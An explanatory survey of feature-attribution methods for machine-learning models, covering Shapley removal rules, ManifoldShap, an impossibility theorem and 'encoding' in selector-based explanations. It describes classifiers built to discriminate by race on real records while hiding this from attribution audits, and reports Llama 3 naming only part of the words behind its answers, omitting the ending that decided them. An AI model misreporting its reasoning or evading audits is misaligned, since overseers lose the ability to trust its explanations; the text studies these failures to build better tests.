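Marginal removal separates f from g by combining x₁ = 1 with values of x₂ from other cases, a combination the thermometers never produce. Weaker correlation causes a milder form of the same problem. In the 90% example, if only x₂ = 1 is known, marginal removal pairs it with x₁ = 0 half the time, although only 10% of real cases with x₂ = 1 have x₁ = 0. The model has to extrapolate to these off-distribution inputs, and the scores are partly computed from its outputs on them.

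Kumar and colleagues give an example common in practice, where an analyst computes one input from two others, X₃ = X₁·X₂. If marginal removal keeps X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 3 but draws X₃ from other records, X₃ will almost never be 6, the value it must have in real data.

Blanking out part of an input creates a related problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as a tumour. When they black out irrelevant regions, the label changes to healthy, although the tumour is still visible. Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a linear correction to its outputs, fitted so that the prediction for a partly blanked input matches the one for the intact input. With this correction, LIME and Shapley-based rankings were better at identifying regions of brain scans that suffice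 to maintain the model's confidence. However, the corrected classifier is a different function from the original, and the correction is fitted to match the prediction for the intact scan even when the tumour itself is blanked out. MCal also addresses blanking in general and does not deal with correlation between inputs.

A dishonest developer can exploit the fact that attribution software evaluates a model on artificial records outside the data distribution. Slack and colleagues, as described by Kumar and colleagues, built classifiers that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the artificial ones. Such a classifier needs a detector to tell the two apart. It decides by race when the detector recognises a real applicant and uses a harmless column otherwise, so the scores attribute its decisions to that column.

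If the data contain an exact copy of the protected attribute, the developer does not need a detector. A model that uses only the copy makes the same decisions as one that uses the attribute itself, but marginal removal gives the attribute a score of zero.

### Arguments for each removal rule

Janzing and colleagues consider only the numbers fed into the program, and they want an input's score to measure the effect of setting its number. Setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, whereas observing x₂ = 1 makes x₁ = 1 more likely, so the resulting change in the expected output includes the influence of x₁.

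Janzing and colleagues criticize the theory behind SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley scores. Its developers, Lundberg and Lee, defined the scores by conditional removal. Because that was hard to compute, they approximated it by marginal removal, assuming that the inputs were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is actually the right quantity, and that changing the software to match its stated definition more closely would make it worse.

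In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want v(S) to be close to the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The conditional expectation is the best guess of that prediction by squared error, and it must account for correlation. They estimate the distribution of the missing inputs in several ways, for example by assuming a joint Gaussian distribution or by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the one being explained.

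The two views can lead to different scores even when a model uses every input. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, and let f = x₁ + x₂. For the case (2, 0), marginal removal gives scores of (2, 0) and conditional removal gives (2.5, −0.5). The marginal score for x₂ is zero because x₂ has its average value. Its conditional score is negative because 0 is below 1, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ = 2.

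Experiments have not settled this dispute, because each group measured accuracy against its own definition. Aas and colleagues used exact conditional Shapley values as the truth. With three equally correlated inputs and a linear model, all their estimates were more accurate than the standard SHAP approximation once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but took the truth to be each input's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal score for a linear model. They repeated the comparison 1,000 times on smartphone sensor data, and the marginal scores naturally came closer to that truth. Both experiments show only that the rules give different answers in practice.

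Frye and colleagues also favour respecting the dependence between inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye's group objects to marginal removal because it evaluates the model on impossible data points. To avoid this, the group uses a neural network to learn the conditional distributions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, by Taufiq and colleagues, discusses another version, which trains a second model to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. Taufiq and colleagues consider the second model even harder to train than the first.

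Kumar and colleagues, who see serious faults in both rules, add that an exact conditional calculation for d inputs requires knowing 2^d distributions. They also report that researchers disagree about whether crediting an unused input is a fault. Adler and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, think such credit can be useful, because a lender can discriminate through postcodes without recording race. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the output.

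### Choosing a rule by purpose

Chen and colleagues respond that each rule suits a different purpose, and give an experiment for each. Their example for marginal removal is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub platform. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by score and then changed them to their average values one at a time, up to a total of ten. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

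Chen and colleagues recognise that this result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. In a linear model, setting an input to its average removes exactly its marginal score from the output, which for logistic regression is the log odds of default. The experiment also changes one input at a time, whereas finding a better-paid job might change several of an applicant's inputs at once.

Their example for conditional removal is a search for genes that influence how leukaemia responds to drugs. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from real patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the values of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then fitted the lasso, a linear regression that tends to select one input from a correlated group and ignore the others. When they ranked the genes by score, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did,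 however many top genes were counted. Spreading credit across correlated genes helps here because the lasso may have selected the wrong member of a group. But it can also give credit to genes that have no effect on the response, so the ranking is better treated as a list of candidates for further tests.

Changing the model can give the same benefit. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with the elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs much as ridge regression does. Marginal scores for the elastic net recovered more of the true genes than marginal scores for the lasso, and worked about as well as conditional scores for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

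Some of the conflict disappears if one stops asking for a separate score for each duplicate. Aas and colleagues suggest reporting scores for groups of dependent inputs. For the two thermometers, the scores add up to 1 for both models under either rule. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent factors. With the average s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the difference d = x₁ − x₂, the two models become

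f = s + 0.5·d

g = s + 100.5·d

In the data, d is always 0, so s receives a score of 1 and d a score of 0, regardless of the rule or model. The scores then describe the temperature in the room, and the engineer can no longer use them to determine which thermometer the model depends on.

Another option is to use causal knowledge, as Martin and Haufe do in cc-Shapley. Sarpong and Commey argue that scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and make the less demanding proposal that authors use a checklist to report choices such as the removal rule.

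### Restricting removal to plausible inputs

Taufiq and colleagues offer a compromise called ManifoldShap. It intervenes on the known inputs, as marginal removal does, but counts only combinations that lie within a region Z of plausible inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

Z can be the region where the data density exceeds some threshold, the smallest region that contains a given share of the data, or the set of inputs that a trained detector classifies as real.

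This restriction guarantees that if two models differ by no more than δ anywhere in Z, their values of v also differ by no more than δ, however much the models differ outside Z. A developer can therefore no longer influence the scores by changing the model's behaviour on implausible inputs.

The drawback is that unused inputs can receive credit again, and the amount depends on which input combinations Z includes. In the 90% example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.45, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 0.05. If Z includes all four combinations, ManifoldShap gives the marginal scores of (0.5, 0). If Z leaves out the two rare ones, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, and the scores become (0.25, 0.25). The unused input then gets more credit than it would under conditional removal.

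Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation with two inputs, a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output was x₁. Conditional removal ranked the unused x₂ first in more than 30% of cases, compared with 4% for ManifoldShap. They then added 5·x₂ to the output outside a region containing 99.9% of the data, which left the model's accuracy intact. After this change, unrestricted interventional scores ranked x₂ first in more than half the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

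They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues, using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Their classifier used only race on real records and switched to two invented columns, both correlated with race, on artificial records. Marginal removal ranked an invented column first more often than race. Conditional removal did too, because of the correlation. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap, though, because the classifier switched exactly at the boundary of Z. An outside auditor would have to guess where a developer's classifier switched.

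Another proposal, by Yeh and colleagues, multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that rare inputs get little weight. Taufiq and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables and let f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f exactly. The product therefore depends only on x₂, and x₁ gets an attribution of zero although it is the only feature the model uses.

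### An impossibility theorem

Many people use attributions to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such checks may be no better than guessing for a large family of attribution methods, defined by two properties.

- Completeness: the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over a reference distribution, called the baseline.
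- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score that its own function would get in isolation.

Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties, but conditional Shapley values lack the second, linearity, when inputs are correlated. In the 90% example, the model is x₁ plus a function of x₂ that is always zero, so linearity would require a score of 0 for x₂, but conditional removal gives 0.2. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover conditional removal with correlated inputs, but this is not evidence that conditional scores do better.

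The theorem further requires the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood where the user wants to know how the model behaves. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

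An example with one input shows how the proof works. Half the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the other half are at 2, and we explain the case x = 0. The first model returns 0 everywhere between −1 and 1, then falls in a straight line to −20 at x = 2. Its average output is −10, so by completeness the input's score is 0 − (−10) = 10, even though the model is flat around x = 0. The second model returns x between −1 and 1, then falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 at x = 2. Its average output is 0, so the score is 0, even though any small change in x around 0 changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model with any local behaviour can receive any score.

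A test for reliance on a watermark should flag models that respond to it (sensitivity) and clear models that don't (specificity). For every test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both quantities refer to the worst case over all the models in question. If a test is certain to flag each responding model with a probability of at least 90%, it cannot promise to clear each harmless model with a probability above 10%. A tester who ignored the model and flagged 90% of cases at random would do as well.

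The theorem does not require correlated inputs, so it would still apply if the data were decorrelated. It concerns changes near one case, but an exact marginal score other than zero still proves the weaker claim that the model uses the input somewhere. The proof assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which would not include a marker that is either present or absent.

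Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, because a worst-case result does not show that attributions fail on the models people train. To test whether a network was sensitive to an input, they varied that input by up to 10% of its range and held the others fixed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores predicted this sensitivity about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, so they provide little evidence about whether a heat map would reveal a watermark that covers hundreds of pixels.

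The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and it leaves several options. All the common methods describe a linear model correctly. The gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the suspect input and checking whether the output changes.

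This direct test never flags a model that ignores the input, and its chance of missing a real dependence approaches zero as the number of runs grows. It requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, because otherwise the output could spike between any two trial values. It can also take many runs. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixel values change by 5%.

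Even with repeated runs, we still have to decide which inputs are realistic. If the first thermometer's reading rises from 1 to 1.05 and the second stays at 1, the output of f rises by 0.05 and that of g by 5.05. If both readings rise by 0.05, as they would in a warmer room, each output rises by 0.05.

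## Proofs and simulations: inputs that decide which other inputs matter

The thermometers and copied columns caused trouble because their values were correlated. An input that decides which other inputs matter can distort an explanation even when all the inputs are independent. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls such an input a control-flow feature. In the paper's example, a model uses hospital records to predict whether patients with chest pain will die. One entry is the level of troponin, which indicates injury to the heart. If the level is abnormal, images of the heart show how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that presents only the heart images, or only the X-ray, leaves out the troponin level, which is the reason for looking at them.

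The example simplifies the medicine. A high troponin level is also a bad sign in itself, so troponin does more than determine which other inputs matter.

### A switch between two coins

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, study a small distribution with a pure switch. The inputs a, b and c are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. The target y copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, and the copy is correct 90% of the time. The best model is therefore

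f(a, b, c) = P(y = 1 | a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.8 · ( c·a + (1 − c)·b )

which is 0.9 if the copied coin is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0.

The probability that y = 1 is 0.5 whatever the value of c, so the switch is independent of the target and has no importance under the association criterion. But a model without c could predict y correctly only 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the full model.

Shapley values credit the switch in some cases and not in others. The table gives the expected output for each group of known inputs in two cases, each written as (a, b, c). Marginal and conditional removal give the same expected outputs because the coins are independent.

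| Known inputs | v at (1, 0, 1) | v at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| a and c | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b and c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With three inputs, the Shapley formula gives a weight of ⅓ to joining first, ⅙ to joining after each one of the other inputs, and ⅓ to joining last. For the switch this gives

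φ(c) at (1, 0, 1) = ⅓ (0.5 − 0.5) + ⅙ (0.9 − 0.7) + ⅙ (0.5 − 0.3) + ⅓ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2

φ(c) at (1, 1, 1) = ⅓ (0.5 − 0.5) + ⅙ (0.9 − 0.7) + ⅙ (0.5 − 0.7) + ⅓ (0.9 − 0.9) = 0

The full scores are (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0). In the second case both coins are 1, so flipping the switch would not change the output, and a score of zero for c is defensible. But b gets 0.1, although the model ignores b whenever c = 1. This score comes from the orders in which b is added before c, when the output could still depend on b.

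A summary over many cases can also hide the switch. When c = 1, c's score is +0.2 if only a is 1, −0.2 if only b is 1, and 0 if the coins match. A chart of c's scores against its values would therefore show no trend.

Many explanations show only the inputs with the largest scores. Here the largest score always belongs to the coin that y copies, so an explanation limited to one input shows a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. If it shows a = 1, a reader who knows how it chooses its input can predict y = 1 with 90% confidence. The value a = 1 alone supports only 70%, because a is the copied coin in half of all cases (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7). The other 20 points come from the explanation's choice of a, which reveals that c = 1.

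Showing the two scores with the largest absolute values solves the problem in this example. The explanation then includes c when the coins differ and both coins when they agree, so the displayed values always support the full 90%.

### Hard switches have no gradient

Gradient methods can miss an input where the function is flat. Let the switch be a continuous input t with a hard threshold at 0, so that f = a if t ≥ 0 and f = b otherwise, where a and b can now be any numbers. The gradient with respect to t is zero everywhere except at the threshold. A smooth network that approximates f has a steep slope in t near the threshold and almost none elsewhere.

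When the path that Integrated Gradients follows crosses the threshold, the sudden jump in output adds nothing to the scores. From the reference (a, b, t) = (0, 0, −1) to the case (3, 1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 3. It depends only on b until the path crosses the threshold at its halfway point, and only on a afterwards. The scores are therefore 1.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for t. They sum to 2 instead of 3 because they leave out the jump from 0.5 to 1.5 at the threshold. Integrated Gradients thus loses its completeness on models with hard switches.

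Some language models contain such switches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 60 questions, and measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. The median gap was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's selection at the one it made for the real input, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

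The study is small, but it makes the comparison within a single model, so the router's selection is a convincing cause of most of the gap. Fixing the selection also changes the question, because the scores then exclude any effect a token has by sending the computation to different experts. The scores can still be useful when the gap is large. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, this order beat random orders for 91% of the outputs examined. The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model, because completeness fails.

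### Why jointly trained selectors drop the switch

Some methods that train a network (the selector) to choose inputs add a second network (the predictor), which predicts the target from only the chosen values. A mask symbol replaces the others. Lei and colleagues proposed this design for text in 2016. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) repeats the usual argument for it, that the selected words must be responsible for the classification because the classifier uses only those words.

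The argument overlooks the selector, which reads the entire input. Jethani and colleagues show that when both networks learn together, the predictor can learn to interpret the selector's choices as well as the selected values. They examine two popular methods, L2X and INVASE. INVASE trains both networks to maximise

E[ log q(y | selected values and their positions) − λ · (number of selected inputs) ]

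where q is the predictor's probability for the correct answer and λ is a price for each selected input. L2X has no price and instead limits the selection to k inputs. The target y can be the recorded outcome or the output of an existing model that someone wants to explain.

In the three-coin example, one selector could choose c and the copied coin, and another could choose only the copied coin. With either selector, the predictor can reach the best possible average log-likelihood, 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. It can do so without c because the second selector chooses a only when c = 1 and b only when c = 0, so the choice of coin reveals c. The objective is −0.325 − 2λ for the first selector and −0.325 − λ for the second, so training favours the selector that omits the switch, c, however small λ is.

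Their Lemma 2 generalises this to any target that follows a decision tree, with switches at the branching points and a different set of inputs at the end of each branch. The proof compares a selector that chooses every input along the branch with one that chooses only the inputs at its end. Because each branch ends in a different set, the predictor can identify the branch from the selected set alone. Both selectors therefore allow equally good predictions, but the one that omits the switches incurs a smaller penalty because it selects fewer inputs.

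Lemma 1 describes a more extreme outcome. If the inputs fully determine the target and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution selects at most one input per case. The selector can compute the class itself and encode it in which input it selects, whatever that input's value. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, far more than the ten needed to encode the digit this way, and selecting further pixels would increase the penalty for selecting inputs without improving the prediction.

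If the target is uncertain, the selector can use its choice of pixels to signal a probability instead of a class. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and the predictor can map each selection to a different forecast.

The same method works for the coins, where the only possible forecasts are 0.9 and 0.1. A selector could choose nothing for 0.9 and always choose b for 0.1. The predictor would again reach −0.325, with an average penalty of only λ/2. The proof of Lemma 2 does not consider this selector, which has an even lower penalty. At the true optimum, joint training therefore hides both the informative coin and the switch, and any input shown in the explanation only encodes the forecast.

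### REAL-X and tests on simulated data

The lemmas describe optimal solutions, which training may not find. To measure what happens in practice, Jethani and colleagues used three simulated datasets, S1 to S3, similar to those previously used to test L2X and INVASE. Each has eleven independent normal inputs and a target that is 0 or 1. The probability of the target follows one of three formulas: A uses inputs 1 and 2, B uses inputs 3 to 6, and C uses inputs 7 to 10. Each dataset uses two of these formulas, and the sign of input 11 determines which one applies. S1 uses A and B, S2 uses A and C, and S3 uses B and C.

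Jethani and colleagues also tested their own method, REAL-X, which prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code. During training, a coin toss determines whether the predictor receives each input, so the pattern of visible inputs carries no information about the target. The predictor has to learn what the values themselves imply, and the selector then learns to choose inputs for this predictor. As a control, they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly.

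The table shows how often each method selected the switch.

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 24.5% | 27.2% |

According to Lemma 2, the jointly trained methods should never select the switch. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's remaining selections of it to incomplete training, and L2X's to a limit k that lets it select more inputs than it needs. The L2X figures fit this explanation. L2X included the switch most often on S3, where it selected five inputs although each formula uses only four.

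The low figures for BASE-X suggest that REAL-X succeeds because of its separate predictor, not its optimisation technique. REAL-X selected more irrelevant inputs than INVASE, at 2.6% to 10.7% of its selections compared with 1.1% to 3.1%.

Even with separate training, the selector may leave out the switch if the penalty λ is too high. In the coin example, adding the switch c to the copied coin raises the log-likelihood of a REAL-X predictor from −0.441 to −0.325, so the selector will include c only if λ is below the difference, 0.116.

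To evaluate selections from any method, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which uses a predictor trained on random subsets in the same way. It measures how well the selected values predict the target, without using any information encoded in the choice of inputs. In practice a single network must handle every possible subset, so they checked it on S1 to S3 against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of the eleven inputs. The separate models gave slightly higher scores but also ranked REAL-X first on all three datasets.

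Their most striking result comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its own predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. When EVAL-X predicted the digit from the same pixel, accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing. In the same comparison, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3% for INVASE and from 93.8% to 86.7% for REAL-X.

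Jethani and colleagues' tuning contributed to the result for L2X. For each method, they chose the smallest selection that kept the method's own predictor within 5% of the accuracy of a model that saw the whole image. A selector that successfully encodes the prediction in its choice of pixels passes this test with very few pixels. But many users would tune a selector the same way, since a short explanation with high accuracy looks ideal.

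The same pattern appeared on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. All the methods reached at least 73% accuracy with their own predictors, but under EVAL-X the three jointly trained methods scored between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 of the X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

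### A definition of encoding

An explanation encodes when its choice of inputs reveals something about the target that the displayed values do not. Puli and colleagues turn this idea into a condition that one can test. Let v be a set of inputs, let x_v be their values, and let E_v be 1 if the method selects exactly the set v and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, with a probability above zero, it produces an explanation for which

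y and E_v are dependent, given x_v

In the coin example, P(y = 1 | a = 1) is 0.7 but rises to 0.9 once we also know that the method selected a, so the method encodes.

Encoding requires both that the displayed values leave open which inputs the method would select and that the selection provide information about the target. A method that always shows a does not encode, because its selection never varies. Showing c together with the copied coin does not encode either, because the displayed value of c already determines the selection. If a separate coin toss decided between a and b, there would also be no encoding, because the selection would vary without providing information about y.

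The definition also covers cases without a switch. Puli and colleagues imagine a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia by showing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it is not. Neither input is related to pneumonia, but a reader who knows the rule can diagnose as accurately as the model. The single pixels that L2X selects work in much the same way.

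Another of their examples is a review that calls the day "terrible" and the film "not great". Taken alone, "terrible" is the stronger sign of a negative review, so a method that selects the most convincing single word may choose it, even though it describes the day. The method first uses the whole text to classify the review as negative, then selects a word that signals that label.

Encoding can also occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues point out that attention weights, which determine how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, can encode when people use them as explanations. In a simple case, a model computes w·a + (1 − w)·b and uses c to set w to 1 or 0. The highest weight always falls on the copied coin, never on c.

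The practical harm to readers is that the explanation can change for no visible reason. Suppose the copy is always correct and that a = 0 and b = 1. The explanation shows b = 1 if c = 0 and a = 0 if c = 1. Someone who compares the two cases sees the explanation and the target change together while a and b stay the same, and cannot tell why. A non-encoding explanation avoids this because the target's distribution given the explanation is the same as its distribution given the displayed values, so the reader does not need to know how the method chose those values.

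### Which evaluations detect encoding

Researchers often judge a selection by how well it predicts the target, and several such evaluations reward encoding. The table applies four of them to the coins, assuming every model is optimal.

| Inputs shown | ROAR: accuracy without them (lower is better) | FRESH: accuracy with only them | EVAL-X: accuracy | EVAL-X: log-likelihood | STRIPE-X (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
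| always c | 70% | 50% | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| always a | 70% | 70% | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| the copied coin (encodes) | 50% | 90% | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| the copied coin and c | 50% | 90% | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model on the rest, and treats a large drop in accuracy as evidence of a good explanation. Without the copied coin, the other coin and the switch are useless for predicting y, so accuracy falls to 50%, and removing the switch as well can't lower it further. ROAR therefore gives the encoding explanation the best possible score and cannot distinguish it from the complete one.

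ROAR also has a weakness unrelated to encoding. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an attribution can gain a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. Suppose the target equals the first of two coins, and an explanation points to the first or the second depending on what the model uses. Replacing it with a rule that always points to the first coin improves the score, because removing that coin always makes the target unpredictable. On three image datasets, blurring the attribution maps improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues attribute this to ROAR giving better scores to attributions that highlight compact patches. When they erased half of each image in a bird dataset, accuracy after retraining was 28% if the erased half was a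 random rectangle and 71% if it consisted of scattered pixels.

Puli and colleagues prove that FRESH fails to detect encoding, but the procedure they analyze is not the one in the original paper. They state that FRESH, like ROAR, predicts the target from the inputs that an explanation leaves out. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) present FRESH as a way to build a text classifier that gives an explanation with each prediction. One model scores the words, an extractor keeps those with high scores, and a separate classifier trains only on the extracted text.

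Their conclusion nevertheless holds for the original design. If the extractor keeps only the copied coin, the classifier receives a single value that agrees with y 90% of the time. It reaches the maximum accuracy without the switch or any information about which coin the value came from. Jain and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction because the classifier has access only to what the extractor keeps. That is true of the classifier, but the extractor may have used the switch to decide what to keep. FRESH does avoid one cause of the problem, since it does not train the extractor to help the classifier and so does not reward it for developing a code.

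EVAL-X does better because its predictor cannot learn the code. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X log-likelihood never encodes, a property they call weak detection. To reach that maximum, the displayed values must predict the target as well as all the inputs together do, so the choice of inputs can add no further information about the target.

Strong detection would require every non-encoding explanation to score above every encoding one. EVAL-X fails this requirement here, since the encoding explanation scores −0.44 and the non-encoding one, which always selects c, scores −0.69. The encoding explanation scores higher because the copied coin is informative even to a reader who doesn't know the rule, whereas c alone is not. A high EVAL-X score therefore does not rule out encoding.

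The choice of measure also matters. EVAL-X assigns a probability of 0.7 to the value of the copied coin when it should assign 0.9, but the predicted class is the same. The encoding selection therefore reaches 90% accuracy, the same as the complete explanation, and only the log-likelihood shows that something is missing. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations also matched the best possible score when the measure was accuracy or ranking quality. The EVAL-X accuracies reported by Jethani and colleagues are therefore limited evidence about switches, although the collapse on MNIST is still clear evidence of a code.

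REAL-X has the same weakness as EVAL-X when it may select only one input. The copied coin has the highest EVAL-X score of any single-input explanation, so a method that optimises this score will encode. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with five inputs, two of them pure noise. Limited to one input, REAL-X made the same selection as the encoding explanation in at least 80% of cases. This result is compatible with its perfect record on S1 to S3, where it could also select the switch, subject to a penalty.

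One could defend such an explanation by arguing that the copied coin is the most useful input to show if there is room for only one. That is reasonable if the reader knows the selection rule. A reader who thinks the displayed coin is the only input that matters will be misled, and allowing the explanation a second input would be a simpler remedy than penalising it.

### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues propose a penalty for encoding. It is the average mutual information between the target and the selection, given the displayed values:

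φ = E[ I( E_v ; y | x_v ) ]

The quantity φ is zero if the explanation does not encode and positive if it does. Puli and colleagues' evaluation, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X log-likelihood minus α·φ, where α sets the strength of the penalty. For the coins, φ is 0.102, so the encoding selection scores lower than always selecting c if α is above about 2.5. They used α = 20 in all their experiments.

Without encoding, the EVAL-X log-likelihood cannot be lower than that of guessing from class frequencies, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes. A STRIPE-X score below this value therefore indicates encoding, provided the estimates behind it are accurate.

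The theorem that STRIPE-X is a strong detector is weaker than it first appears, because no single α separates all encoding explanations from all others. For any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a sufficiently large α ranks them correctly, but the α required depends on how strongly the first one encodes. With continuous inputs, a method could show the complete explanation almost always and encode in only a tiny fraction of cases. Its penalty would be close to zero, and for any fixed α it could still score above an explanation that always shows c. This may be harmless in practice, because such a method misleads hardly anyone.

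STRIPE-X's estimates can also be wrong, because they depend on one model that predicts the target from any subset of inputs and another that predicts the selection. Puli and colleagues construct an example in which a badly fitted evaluator gives a perfect score to an explanation that shows only noise. A large α also magnifies errors in the estimate of φ, so a sound explanation could receive a poor score.

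They tested the evaluations on images with two colour patches on the left and two real photographs of cats or dogs on the right. If the colour was blue, the upper photograph determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did. An explanation that showed only the deciding photograph received the same ROAR score as one that also showed the colour. EVAL-X scored the explanation that showed only the deciding photograph at −0.41, better than the −0.61 for one that always showed the lower photograph. STRIPE-X reversed this order, scoring them −0.87 and −0.61 respectively. When REAL-X could select only one of the four patches, it chose the deciding photograph rather than a colour patch for every image in the dataset.

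### Explanations written by a language model

When a language model names the words behind its own answer, it can omit a switch, an input that decides which other inputs matter. Puli and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", so the ending determined which adjective applied to the film. Llama 3 had to classify the opinion of the film as positive or negative and select the words that mattered.

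For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When Puli and colleagues changed the ending so that "resplendent" described the film instead, the model selected only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that described the film and left out the ending. The STRIPE-X score, calculated for the five most common selections, was −2.78, far below the floor of −0.69.

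The comparison of endings is the stronger evidence, because it requires no fitted evaluator. The adjectives stayed the same and only the ending changed, so the ending must have influenced the selection, although the explanation did not mention it.

The prompt may have encouraged the omission. Its instructions were to include all the words the model had looked at, but also to select "as few words as possible", and a model that follows the second instruction will tend to return a single adjective. The penalty λ has the same effect on a trained selector. Repeating the test without the second instruction would show how much of the omission it caused. The test also covers only one model from 2024 and one artificial type of review, so it does not show how often newer models leave out such words or whether they do so in ordinary text.

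## Simulated datasets with known answers

Puli and colleagues could detect Llama 3's omission in the review experiment because they had written the reviews and knew which words determined the answer. Researchers who simulate a dataset also write its data-generating process, so they know which inputs carry information about the target and can measure how much credit an attribution method gives to the others. Datasets S1 to S3 were used this way for switches, and most of the tests below concern correlated noise.

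### Building the test

A complete test has five steps.

1. Write the process that generates the inputs, the noise and the target.
2. Fix the known answer, the list of inputs that deserve credit.
3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new cases.
4. Change individual inputs and check that the output responds as the intended rule implies.
5. Compute the attributions and score them against the known answer.

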